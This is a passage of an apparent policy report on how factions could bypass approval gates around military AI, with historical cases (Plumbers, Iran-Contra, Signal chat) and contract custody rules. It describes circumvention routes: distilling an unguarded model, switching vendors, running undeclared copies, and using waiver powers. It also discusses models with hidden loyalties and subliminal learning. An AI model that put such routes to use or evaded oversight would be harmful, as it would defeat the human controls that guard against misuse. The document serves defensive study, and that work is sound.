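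Other research suggests that a smaller model can gain a lot from training on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own reasoning model, R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47 per cent. Size matters too, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 28.9 per cent after training on the same examples as the 32-billion-parameter model.

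Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained a model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. The student model had already learned a great deal before this training. It went from solving 8 of the competition's 30 problems to 15, and to 17 when they also made it reason for longer. On a test of graduate-level science questions, its score rose only from 49 to about 57 per cent. Training on a small set of answers seems to help a model use what it already knows more than it adds new knowledge.

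These tests have clear right answers, so the results may be a poor guide to how well a model would plan a military operation. The number of exchanges is also only a rough guide to how much a model gains from them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, argued after Anthropic's announcement that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much to its next large model. The s1 result shows that far fewer well-chosen exchanges can matter for a narrow skill.

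Distillation could let a faction get around an approval gate through ordinary use. A gate that blocks dangerous commands will usually let officials ask routine questions, and a faction could collect the answers over several months and use them to train an unguarded student model. It might not bother when public models are only months behind the best closed ones. The effort makes more sense if the ministry has trained its model on secret material, because training on the answers could give the student some of the resulting skill without access to the material. Query limits would help against bulk collection, though 1,000 questions would hardly stand out in a busy office.

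### Several vendors can replace one another or check one another

Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several independent providers. If one developer has hidden a loyalty in its model, the other developers' models should be unaffected, and the compromised model alone should not be enough for a coup. Relying on a sole supplier would create a single point of failure, whether through deliberate sabotage or an ordinary security flaw. Models from different developers could also monitor one another in high-stakes work.

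In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic's refusal to drop its two prohibitions had little force once another company was willing to sign. If the filters that OpenAI describes in *Our agreement with the Department of War* block an official's request, the official could try it on a model from a supplier without such filters.

The two goals conflict because "several vendors" can describe opposite arrangements. An official may be able to use any one of the models, or the system may require models from different vendors to agree before a command goes ahead.

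Imagine that each vendor's model has the same probability *h* of containing a hidden loyalty that would help the faction, and that the cases are independent. With *m* vendors, the chance that the faction can find at least one helpful model is

$$P_{\text{any}}=1-(1-h)^m$$

whereas the chance that every model would help is

$$P_{\text{all}}=h^m$$

If *h* is 5 per cent, three interchangeable vendors give the faction about a 14 per cent chance of finding a compromised model. If all three models have to agree, the chance that all are compromised is about 1 in 8,000. Nobody knows the real value of *h*, but whatever it is, adding vendors reduces the risk only if their models must all agree, and increases it if the faction needs just one.

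Forethought's main proposal falls between these arrangements. Each provider would supply part of the force, so a compromised model would control only its own part. Each part would have to be small for this to limit the damage, since a coup can succeed with a small share of a country's forces. Dividing the force also would not stop an official from sending an unlawful order to whichever part is most likely to obey.

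Separate contracts also may not give a government independent models. The eight companies in the May agreements are SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of them sell access to other developers' models, so a ministry could sign with three suppliers and receive the same weights from each. Forethought similarly argues that if all weapon makers use AI from one project, that project could still subvert every weapon.

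Distillation can weaken independence further. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write number sequences that did not mention them. A student model trained on those sequences then named owls as its favourite animal in about 60 per cent of answers, up from 12 per cent. The effect disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models, so it is less of a concern between rival companies' models than between versions of one company's model. A preference for owls is also very different from a hidden loyalty. Still, a buyer who wants independent models should ask what each one was trained on, as well as who sells it.

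A ministry can keep several suppliers without letting every supplier's model be used for the same dangerous act. It could let analysts choose among models for translation and summaries, but require a second vendor's model to review any proposed strike before it reaches the human approvers. The second model would add no people to the quorum. It could catch an error or a hidden bias, but two models trained on similar data may make the same error.

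### One rule for every model that reaches the system

An approval rule on the weapon or database itself still works when officials can download a model or the ministry buys a substitute. Every request would pass through one gateway, which alone would hold the credential that the system accepts. A payment above a certain amount, for example, would need three approvals whether Claude, ChatGPT or a clerk prepared it.

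A gateway in front of the data would have been useful during the Pentagon's migration because it could have stayed in place throughout. Separate gates around each model would have needed rebuilding and retesting as the Pentagon replaced Claude with other models, under a deadline and with users impatient to resume work.

The rule has to add up requests across all the models. If an analyst may open 20 tax files a day through each of eight models, the analyst can open 160 files without exceeding any limit. The gateway therefore has to count requests by person and by purpose. It also has to combine the counts of people who work together, because five analysts with 20 files each can pool the results. An office that legitimately needs thousands of records, such as a fraud unit, would need a standing approval, which a faction could try to use for its own requests.

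A gateway at the weapon would have missed most of what the Pentagon used Claude for. According to Kahn, Claude read information and produced text for people, and was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon. A useful rule would have controlled access to the intelligence data, before a model turned it into a list of possible targets. Even there, a gateway could identify which records someone requested but might not distinguish a list of enemy officers from the first draft of a list of domestic opponents.

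The gateway also concentrates control. If eight models had separate gates under different administrators, a fault in one gate would expose only one route, while a fault in a shared gateway would expose the system to every model. Maven is an obvious place for the gateway because the models reach much of the military's intelligence through it, but Palantir operates Maven. A quorum of three or five officials would make no difference if two Palantir engineers could change the rule on their own.

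## How have officials run parallel operations outside government controls before?

There is no public record of officials building a secret AI system to escape an approval rule. Officials have run other operations in secret because the regular agencies would have refused to help or because a law barred the operations. Investigators later documented two American cases in detail. In 1971, a small White House team organised a burglary at a psychiatrist's office. In the mid-1980s, staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president, used private companies to supply guerrilla fighters after Congress had cut off funding.

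### The White House Plumbers

In June 1971 *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War leaked by the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg. President Nixon's staff wanted to stop further leaks and discredit Ellsberg. The FBI was already investigating him, but Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman later testified that the bureau was not treating the case as urgent. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, had blocked a White House plan in 1970 to allow break-ins against domestic targets. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had no legal authority to police Americans at home.

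The White House therefore set up its own investigations unit, whose members called themselves the Plumbers because their job was to stop leaks. Two aides, Egil Krogh and David Young, ran it. Krogh recruited Gordon Liddy, a former FBI agent and prosecutor who, according to The History Reader, joined the White House staff on 20 July. Charles Colson, the president's counsel, brought in Howard Hunt, who had retired from the CIA the year before. The White House paid their wages, but the cash for the burglary came from outside. Congressional investigators traced about $5,000 to a loan Colson arranged from a Washington public-relations man, who was later repaid with money from a dairy farmers' group.

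The unit still needed equipment, and Hunt got it from the CIA, his former employer. *Involvement of the CIA in Improper Activities for the White House*, part of the Rockefeller Commission's 1975 inquiry, describes how. On 7 July, a caller told General Robert Cushman, the CIA's deputy director, that Hunt had "pretty much carte blanche". Notes by Cushman's secretary name Ehrlichman as the caller, though Ehrlichman did not remember calling. Two weeks later, Hunt asked Cushman for a disguise and false papers for a single operation. The next day, a CIA technician gave him a wig, glasses, a voice-altering device, and a driving licence and other cards in a false name.

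On 25 August Hunt returned for more help, introduced Liddy to the technician only as "George" and obtained a hidden camera. The two men then flew to California and photographed the office of Dr Lewis Fielding, Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The technician met Hunt at Dulles airport at six in the morning on 27 August, and a CIA laboratory developed the film.

By then the acting head of the technical division was uneasy because Hunt had not returned the false papers, had brought along a stranger and kept asking for things. His complaint reached Cushman, who told Ehrlichman that same morning that the agency could not meet Hunt's requests. The CIA had stopped helping out of ordinary concern about overdue equipment, but the Plumbers already had their photographs. On 3 September, three Cuban exiles whom Hunt had recruited broke into Fielding's office, where they seem to have found nothing useful.

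The Rockefeller Commission found no evidence that the CIA knew about the planned burglary. Nixon's lawyers had kept his papers from the commission, so this finding rests mainly on the agency's own records and testimony. The commission criticised the CIA for not applying its normal rules, which would have required Hunt to disclose where and when he meant to use the materials. The agency was also preparing a psychological profile of Ellsberg for Young. According to the History News Network, the officials responsible did not realise that Hunt was involved, so they never connected the profile with the disguises.

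The burglary stayed secret for almost 20 months and came out because the organisers used some of the same people again. In June 1972 police caught five men inside the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, including two who had broken into Fielding's office, and investigators linked them to Hunt and Liddy. A CIA background paper quotes Nixon as later admitting that he had learned Hunt belonged to the special unit and worried about where the Watergate investigation might lead. In April 1973 John Dean, the White House counsel, told prosecutors about the Fielding burglary. The Justice Department already had copies of Hunt's photographs from the CIA, but nobody there had understood what they showed. The judge in Ellsberg's trial dismissed the charges in May.

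### Iran-Contra and the Boland Amendment

The CIA had been supplying the contras, armed groups fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, openly enough for Congress to argue about it every year. From 12 October 1984, a law known as the Boland Amendment barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending its funds, directly or indirectly, on military operations in Nicaragua. Other rules required the president to approve any covert operation in writing and the government to notify Congress. These rules worked much like an authorization gate with two approvers, except that Congress did not have to consent.

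President Reagan wanted the contras kept together "body and soul", as his national security adviser put it. The job went to Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the National Security Council staff. According to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987), the president never approved North's supply operation in writing and nobody notified Congress.

The administration's defenders argued that the NSC staff was not an intelligence agency and that the law did not cover money from foreign governments or private donors. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who prosecuted the case, thought the exact reading of the law mattered little. In *The Operational Conspiracy*, he describes the charge that North and three others had defrauded the United States by deceiving Congress. A judge accepted that this would be a crime, but a jury never considered the charge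 because the administration refused to declassify evidence needed for the trial. Juries convicted North and his superior, John Poindexter, on other charges, but appeals courts overturned the convictions because testimony the two men had given Congress under immunity might have influenced the trials.

### The Enterprise

North turned to Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and Secord's business partner Albert Hakim to run the operation. They called their network of companies the Enterprise. From the summer of 1985, it bought weapons, flew them to Central America and dropped them to contra fighters.

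In 1986, when Congress was about to let the CIA support the contras again, North and Secord tried to sell their supply network to the agency. The Independent Counsel's *The Enterprise and Its Finances* describes an inventory by the network's manager that listed 25 salaried employees and about $4.1 million in assets, including four cargo planes and a secret airstrip in Costa Rica. The CIA did not want the network, but it unknowingly bought a shipload of the Enterprise's weapons through intermediaries and learned from a newspaper who had owned them.

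North also used the government's own arrangements. In April 1986 the State Department was paying for an aircraft to carry humanitarian supplies, which Congress had allowed. The contractor who leased the aircraft also worked for Secord, and North had the aircraft drop weapons instead. An overseer checking the State Department's contract would have found a lawful flight programme with a known supplier.

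Foreign governments supplied much of the early money. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million in 1984 and 1985, at first to accounts that the contras controlled. After a meeting in Miami in June 1985, donations went straight to the Enterprise, which decided what the contras would receive. The larger source was the sale of American missiles to Iran, a separate secret policy meant to free hostages in Lebanon. The Enterprise acted as the government's agent in these sales but charged far more than it passed on to the Treasury.

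| Money in the Enterprise's Swiss accounts | Millions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Total received | 47.6 |
| Received for US arms sold to Iran, and for replacement missiles sold to Israel | 30.3 |
| Paid to the United States for those arms | 12.2 |
| Spent on weapons and other costs for the contras | 17.6 |
| Still in the accounts when Switzerland froze them | 7.8 |

After about $2.1 million in direct expenses, the arms sales left the Enterprise with about $16 million, which Walsh believed belonged to the government. At least $3.6 million of that went to the contra supply flights. Secord, Hakim and an associate also took about $4.6 million in profits on weapons for the contras. To hide the mark-up from their customers, they created a shell company with almost the same name as their Portuguese supplier, so that payments to themselves would look like payments for guns. Investigators later read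 a memorandum in which their Swiss money manager explained the shell's purpose to his assistant.

The accounts were also vulnerable to mistakes. The Sultan of Brunei agreed to give $10 million, but North's secretary apparently miscopied an account number, and the money never arrived.

### A separate channel, built with government equipment

North could not use the CIA's communications system to discuss the flights without the agency's headquarters finding out. He and Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica and one of his most useful helpers, instead communicated through KL-43s, encryption devices that the National Security Agency had supplied. Secord's people at the Salvadoran air base also had them. A KL-43 is a small terminal that encrypts a typed message before the user sends it over an ordinary telephone line or radio link, as *KL-43C* on the hobbyist site jproc.ca explains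 for one version.

The government had issued the secure equipment but could not see the conversations held on it. In one message, North told Fernandez that he wanted another man present for certain operations, because mistakes could implicate them both in something that should be "deniable for both of us". Fernandez hid the nature of these contacts from his superiors, but telephone company records showed that he called North more than 100 times in about 15 months.

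North and Poindexter were less careful in their messages to each other, which they sent on PROFS, the office message system that the NSC staff used every day. In May 1986 Poindexter complained on PROFS that North's role was becoming too public and told him to "generate a cover story that I have insisted that you stop". North replied, "Done."

### How the secret came out

North testified that the press in Cuba, Nicaragua and the Soviet Union had reported on his operation, and American newspapers described parts of it in the summer of 1985. Congressional committees asked the White House whether the reports were true. Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, assured them in writing that the staff was obeying the law, and North later denied his role to the House Intelligence Committee in person. The members' suspicions were correct, but they had no records of their own to check the answers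 against.

Investigators outside Congress also came close to discovering the operation. After a television report in the summer of 1986, Customs officers began investigating a company that had supplied aircraft. The congressional committees counted seven cases in which NSC staff had interfered with Customs or Justice Department investigations.

On 5 October 1986, Nicaraguan forces shot down one of the Enterprise's cargo planes. Three of the crew died, and the fourth, an American named Eugene Hasenfus, told his captors he was working for the CIA. The administration denied any connection. The FBI began interviewing staff at the Miami air carrier that serviced the planes, and on 8 October North called a senior FBI official to say the carrier had done nothing illegal.

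The Iranian half of the affair became public separately. On 3 November the Lebanese magazine *Al-Shiraa* reported that the United States had sold arms to Iran. Reagan said three days later that the story had "no foundation", but the attorney general, Edwin Meese, had to begin an inquiry. On 22 November one of Meese's officials found a memorandum in North's office that North had failed to shred. It connected the arms sales to the contras by describing how profits from the sales would be used to fund them. Meese announced the diversion on 25 November, the day Poindexter resigned and North lost his job.

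Poindexter and North had meanwhile been deleting their messages. The Los Angeles Times' *Agent Tells of Poindexter-North Parleys* (1990) reports trial testimony that Poindexter's files fell from more than 5,000 messages to none in two days, and North's from 737 to one. The message left in North's files was a note from Poindexter allowing North to write to him without going through channels.

An official told the Los Angeles Times in 1987 that the staff had believed deleted messages disappeared. But the White House Communications Agency, which ran the system, had backup tapes, from which investigators recovered some of the messages. The aircraft and the magazine had already exposed the operation, but the tapes made it much harder for North and Poindexter to dispute who had known what. Bank records later provided similar evidence. Hakim gave Congress a set in 1987 that misdated one distribution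 of profits by a year, which hid how he and Secord had split the money. Prosecutors also obtained the Swiss records through a legal-assistance treaty.

### The Signal chat and TeleMessage

A recent case involved only communications and records. In March 2025, senior American officials used a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss imminent air strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Somebody had added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to the chat by mistake (Breaking Defense, 2025).

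The Defense Department Inspector General (2025) found that specific details of the attack had appeared in the chat about two hours before it began. Inspectors found that some of the messages in the magazine's transcript that Hegseth had sent from his personal phone matched a classified email from the regional commander. Hegseth declined an interview but said in a written statement that he had the authority to decide what needed protection and had shared an unclassified summary. The inspector general agreed that he could declassify the information, but found that his use of a personal phone and an unapproved app broke department policy. The department had also failed to keep the messages as official records. Straight Arrow News' *‘Signalgate’ report lands today, intensifying fight over Hegseth’s messaging* reports that officials described other Signal groups used for government business, which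 the inspectors could not fully check because Hegseth did not give them his phone.

TeleMessage sold a modified version of Signal that addressed the problem of missing records by copying each message to an archive for the employer. At a cabinet meeting on 30 April, a Reuters photographer photographed the app on the phone of Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser. Days later the news site 404 Media reported that a hacker had stolen customer data from TeleMessage, including the contents of some messages, and the company suspended the service. Reuters later found more than 60 government users in the stolen data. There is no public evidence that the March chat used this app or that the hacker obtained Waltz's messages. But the theft shows that an archive needs its own protection, because it gathers in one place messages that would otherwise be spread across users' phones.

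Unlike North, who ran a parallel operation, the officials in the chat moved only their conversation outside the government's system. The president had ordered the strikes on Yemen, regular forces carried them out with money from Congress, and the officials held posts in which they would normally have discussed such a plan.

### What gave the operations away

| | Plumbers | Iran-Contra | Signal chat |
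| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Four core members, three burglars, several senior aides | About 25 salaried staff, plus officials, couriers and suppliers | About 18, including the journalist |
| Money | White House wages and about $5,000 in outside cash | $47.6 million through Swiss accounts | Normal budget |
| Equipment | CIA disguises and camera | Cargo planes, a ship, an airstrip | Phones |
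| Communications | Meetings and telephone calls | KL-43s, telephones, office messages | Signal |
| Records | CIA notes and copies of photographs | Bank files, memoranda, backup tapes | Largely not retained |
| What exposed it | Arrests at a later burglary, then Dean's account | A lost aircraft and a foreign press report | A wrong contact in the chat |

None of these cases came to light through financial records. Tens of millions of dollars passed through the Enterprise's accounts, but Congress learned the amounts only after the affair was public. Accounts and invoices became useful once investigators knew whose to demand. The Enterprise's planes did more to expose Iran-Contra, because they had to fly over people who were trying to shoot them down, a risk that a secret office operating only in Washington would not have faced.

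No salaried member of the Enterprise brought it down by going to Congress. People's accounts mattered more after an accident, when a prisoner, a frightened lawyer or an official facing questions began to explain it. Even Dean spoke only when prosecutors were closing in. Three cases are far too few to show how often each clue exposes an operation, and the table can't include operations that nobody discovered.

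### What AI staff could change

Extending these cases to AI is an inference. If AI replaced many of a leader's subordinates, as Forethought warns could happen, fewer people would be able to reveal a secret. Suppose each participant independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the operation. The chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent with 25 participants and about 10 per cent with five. This calculation probably overstates the chance of exposure, because colleagues who share a cause, an employer and a fear of prison do not decide independently. The Enterprise's staff kept quiet even while newspapers were printing parts of the story.

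An AI system could plausibly have done some of the Enterprise's work, such as planning flights, comparing arms prices, keeping accounts and drafting false answers to Congress. Building the airstrip, persuading foreign officials and loading the weapons would still have taken people. Replacing Hasenfus would have required cargo drones as well as AI. If one had been shot down, Nicaragua would still have had the wreckage, but no prisoner to question.

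An operation that mainly handles information could be much smaller still. A ministerial office that wanted to identify political opponents from intercepted messages might need only one administrator and a server costing several hundred thousand dollars, compared with the $1.8 million that the Enterprise paid for four aircraft. The server would sit in an ordinary room, and the office might already have the messages. Arresting those opponents would again involve many other people, but the secret part of the work would be finished by then.

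AI could also replace the people who become suspicious while doing routine work. The CIA's technical chief cut Hunt off partly because his requests felt wrong. A program that issued equipment to anyone with White House approval would have kept supplying him, but one that required borrowers to return old loans before getting new ones would have stopped him before he got the camera. The result depends on which rule the agency gives the program and whether a senior official can waive it.

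Once an inquiry had begun, investigators would have fewer witnesses but possibly better records. An AI system can log every instruction and answer word for word, whereas Poindexter told Congress that he could not recall anything from a two-and-a-half-hour lunch with the director of the CIA. But whoever administers the system can turn off the logging or delete the files. Investigators recovered the PROFS messages because another agency ran the machines and held the tapes, while in an undeclared deployment the faction's own administrator would control the machines and any backups.

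Records of the money and hardware would be harder to erase, because the bank, the server's seller and the electricity supplier keep their own. An investigator would still need a reason to ask for them. Swiss banks held records of the Enterprise's transfers throughout the operation, but these became evidence only after a plane had crashed in Nicaragua and a Beirut magazine had published its story.

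## What can a government demand about custody in its contracts?

Investigators were lucky that the Swiss banks had recorded the Enterprise's transfers for their own purposes. A government buying an AI model can arrange for better records in advance, through a contract that requires the vendor, the cloud company and the agency to record where the weights are and who copies them. The main American rules on buying AI require only parts of this, and most protect the data officials enter into a model rather than the model itself.

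### What a custody clause would have to specify

An auditor needs a register of every machine that holds the weights, with the names of the people who can copy them, because a clause that only tells the contractor to protect the weights gives the auditor nothing to check. The register has to include test and backup copies, which people easily forget. A backup is as complete as the copy in daily use, and a forgotten test copy made it possible to bypass the three-of-five rule in the ministry example.

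Fine-tuned versions, which are models trained further on new material, need their own entries because their fingerprints differ from that of the vendor's original file. Unless the contract explicitly covers fine-tuned versions, an agency could also argue that its version is a new model outside the contract.

The company that signs the contract may not be the one that stores the file, so the clause has to bind subcontractors too. Claude, for example, reached the Defense Department through other companies' platforms. The clause should also require a record of each vendor support session, showing which engineer connected, which commands the engineer entered and who supervised.

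The agency should have to notify someone outside it before each new deployment starts, because a notice that arrives a month later is little use against an operation that lasts a week. When the contract ends, the contractor should have to certify that it has deleted every copy on the register and accept a penalty if another one turns up. The contractor can't offer more than this, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

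An auditor independent of both the vendor and the agency has to check that the custody terms are being followed. The vendor does not want to lose a customer, and the agency's leaders may be the people running an extra copy of the model.

### The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026

The closest American equivalent of a custody rule is in the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress's annual defence policy act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the secretary of defense to write a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, and then to change the contract rules so that companies have to follow it. The protected technology expressly includes model weights, and the rules will apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under an agreement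 with the department.

The framework must address theft, tampering and insider threats in the department's own workforce. *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that these provisions could help against insiders as well as outsiders. That is plausible for a disloyal technician, but Congress designed the strictest requirements with highly capable hackers in mind. It did not require a register of copies, notice of new deployments, proof of deletion or an outside auditor, and left the secretary to decide whether the framework includes any of them.

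The section also treats companies and the department differently. Companies will face a contract rule that the department can enforce. For the department's own systems, the framework covers theft, tampering, monitoring and incident reporting, so it should apply to an office that copies weights onto its own server. But the secretary writes the framework and would have to enforce it against his own staff.

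A companion provision, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the secretary 180 days to produce a department-wide AI security policy. The policy has to cover tampering and "model extraction", in which someone reconstructs a model from its answers. The provision also required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026, including an assessment of the risks from unauthorized AI software. The report could help overseers find undeclared deployments, although the department would be reporting on itself. It was still pending in early August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

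Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. The lawyer Ferraro explains in *CMMC for AI* that the department only had to give Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026. Congress also wanted the department to build the new AI rules on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its existing scheme for checking contractors' security. The office of the department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) reports that the department has suspended CMMC's expansion beyond its first phase, which began in November 2025. Contractors still have to protect defence information.

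The framework may still arrive, because cybersecurity is one of the few areas of AI safety on which Congress and the Pentagon appear to agree, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

The NDAA for fiscal 2027 could add to these rules. Draft text from the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, as well as a framework for deploying models rapidly. A Senate bill, S.4656, would count the "theft, unauthorized access, unauthorized acquisition, or exfiltration" of a defence contractor's model weights as an incident, according to the text on GovInfo. This would cover a stolen copy, but perhaps not one that a senior official had authorized. POGO (2026), a government watchdog, described the 2027 act as "almost done", so it is not yet clear whether the final text will include either proposal.

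### Rules that protect the data instead

Civilian agencies follow *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its stated aim is for agencies to buy trustworthy AI quickly and at a reasonable cost. It covers a purchase from market research to the end of the contract, with directives on privacy, intellectual property, performance and dependence on a single vendor. These mostly protect an agency from a bad deal. Making it easier to switch vendors also makes it easier to substitute an unguarded model.

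The General Services Administration (GSA) went further with a standard clause for contracts to buy language models. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the final version on 28 September, which took effect on 19 October. The clause applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

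GSA's clause would cover much of what a custody clause needs if its terms for government data also applied to model weights. It generally confines the data to agreed premises or authorized cloud services, requires contractors to delete it when the contract ends, and gives the agency an audit trail, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Subcontractors that handle the data must follow the applicable terms. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that hosting and support companies may see the data "only to the extent necessary" for the contract.

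GSA instead agreed with the suppliers that the duties should apply wherever government data goes. That makes sense for privacy, because a citizen's records need the same protection whichever company's model processes them. But a faction's second copy of a model may contain no government data when someone makes it, and the clause gives nobody a reason to record that copy.

The government owns developments made specifically for it, while the contractor keeps the underlying model. Full fine-tuning mixes the two parties' property, because it changes the original weights and saves the result as one file. Splitting the ownership does not settle who has to delete that file. The March draft would have gone further by giving the government the fine-tuned versions made under a contract, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026).

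Contractors must also give notice within seven days if they make a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or performance, and disclose whether they have modified it for a foreign government. Neither duty would cover a second installation of an unchanged model for a faction inside an agency, because the faction would be part of the contractor's own customer and the installation would not change the model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a company selling another developer's model may depend on that developer for news of changes and security incidents. It would also depend on the developer for a register of weights.

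The Defense Department's cloud rules, including its Impact Levels, also focus on data. The department's standard cloud clause has long required contractors to keep government data in the United States unless a contracting officer allows otherwise. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, a 2026 rewrite of its contract rules on information security, opens with bans on certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. The most useful custody terms are in the rules that followed the Microsoft episode, which require a technically qualified escort for foreign engineers and a log of the commands. A contract could apply these requirements to everyone who maintains a model.

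| Custody term | NDAA section 1513 | GSA clause | Defense cloud rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations of the weights | Storage and hosting covered, details left to the secretary | Government data only | Government data only |
| Who may copy them | Theft and insider risk covered, no specific limit | Not for weights | General access controls |
| Test and backup copies | Not named | Not for weights | Not for weights |
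| Fine-tuned versions | Weights of acquired systems covered | Ownership only | Not for weights |
| Subcontractors | Companies with a departmental agreement | Those that handle government data | Those that handle defence information |
| Support sessions | Not named | Access to data limited to what the work needs | Qualified escorts and logs for foreign staff |
| Notice of a new deployment | Not named | Notice of some model changes | Approval of the cloud service, not each copy |
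| Proof of deletion | Not named | Government data only | Government data only |
| Independent auditor | Not named | Audit trail goes to the agency | Government's own inspectors |
| Main threat | Hackers and disloyal staff | Careless vendors and foreign governments | Hackers and foreign staff |

### RAND's five security levels

A contract also has to state how well each location must protect the weights. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The report identifies 38 ways of attacking a developer to steal its weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company. The report then defines five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers a site should be able to stop.

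| Level | What the site should withstand |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets or make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations |

Even the top level does not guarantee security. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres, describes a site that "could plausibly thwart" such operations by attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

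Developers have said little about how secure their model weights are. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that nobody had publicly stated the companies' security levels. It added that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, although developers would probably confine them to data centres over time. Anthropic came closer than most to a public position in May 2025, when it announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4. Its standard covered criminal groups and most other non-state attackers but excluded sophisticated insiders, so a buyer worried about administrators would have needed more than it promised.

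Each security level applies to the place where a copy is kept, so a contract has to set a level for every copy. An SL5 data centre gives little protection if a subcontractor keeps a test copy at SL2, because a thief will target the subcontractor. The levels also cover only part of what a developer might lose. In a later report, RAND applies a similar scale to the techniques used to build models. These techniques are harder to contain because they are spread across documents, code and people's memories.

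A more basic problem for an approval gate is that RAND's scale measures how hard it is to steal the weights, and an official who can order a site's administrators to copy them does not need to steal them. A government could require SL5 at every site, at great expense, and a minister could still order a secret second deployment.

### The "any lawful use" instruction

While Congress was asking for tighter security, the Defense Department was trying to remove suppliers' limits on how it used their models. On 9 January 2026 it issued three memoranda on AI and data, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth's AI strategy, one of the three, told an under secretary to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, which meant by 8 July. (The text quoted by the R Street Institute's *Tech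 leader* gives the job to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, while Defense One (2026) names the one for research and engineering.)

The department's reason was that it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Otherwise, officers would have to know each supplier's own prohibitions, and a company could forbid something that Congress allows. The dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to give up its two prohibitions.

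One objection is that the law on military force was not written with AI in mind. Defense One explains that, under the instruction, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to the department's use of force in general. A use can also be lawful because legislators have not yet considered it. In practice, the department's own lawyers would be the first to judge whether a use is lawful, and in Iran-Contra the administration's defenders argued that the Boland Amendment did not apply to the National Security Council's staff.

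The White House has since restated some limits in its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026. The memorandum prohibits the use of AI for unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. It also directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. A vendor might worry that it could lose its contracts for repeatedly objecting to extra copies.

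GSA proposed similar language for civilian purchases and then withdrew it. Its March draft would have barred suppliers from refusing requests because of their own policies, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). The draft also included a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA dropped that licence from the June draft after industry objected, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

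A vendor can let the department use a model for any lawful purpose and still insist on custody terms that require the department to tell it where each copy is. But a government lawyer could argue that running another copy for a lawful purpose is itself a lawful use, so the contract should state that the custody terms apply whatever the purpose.

### The buyer can waive the clause

Even if a government agreed to every custody term described above, the agency would be the party entitled to enforce them, and it could choose not to. The vendor could object, but it may prefer to sell a second deployment. Other people usually can't enforce the contract and may not know that it has changed.

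Existing rules allow exceptions. Under the GSA clause, a contracting officer can consent in writing to government data being held elsewhere. The Defense Department's January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Keeping a register and giving notice of each deployment would slow delivery a little, so the board could waive contract requirements to do so.

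A power to grant exceptions is another route around the gate. Let *q* be the quorum, *g* the smallest number of government administrators who can bypass it, and *w* the smallest number of people who can authorize an exception and carry it out. The effective threshold is then

$$T = \min(q,\ g,\ w)$$

If one contracting officer can approve a second deployment and one administrator can install and connect it, *w* is two, so a quorum of three no longer determines the threshold. The officer's approval leaves a document, but this helps the defender only if somebody outside the agency receives a copy.

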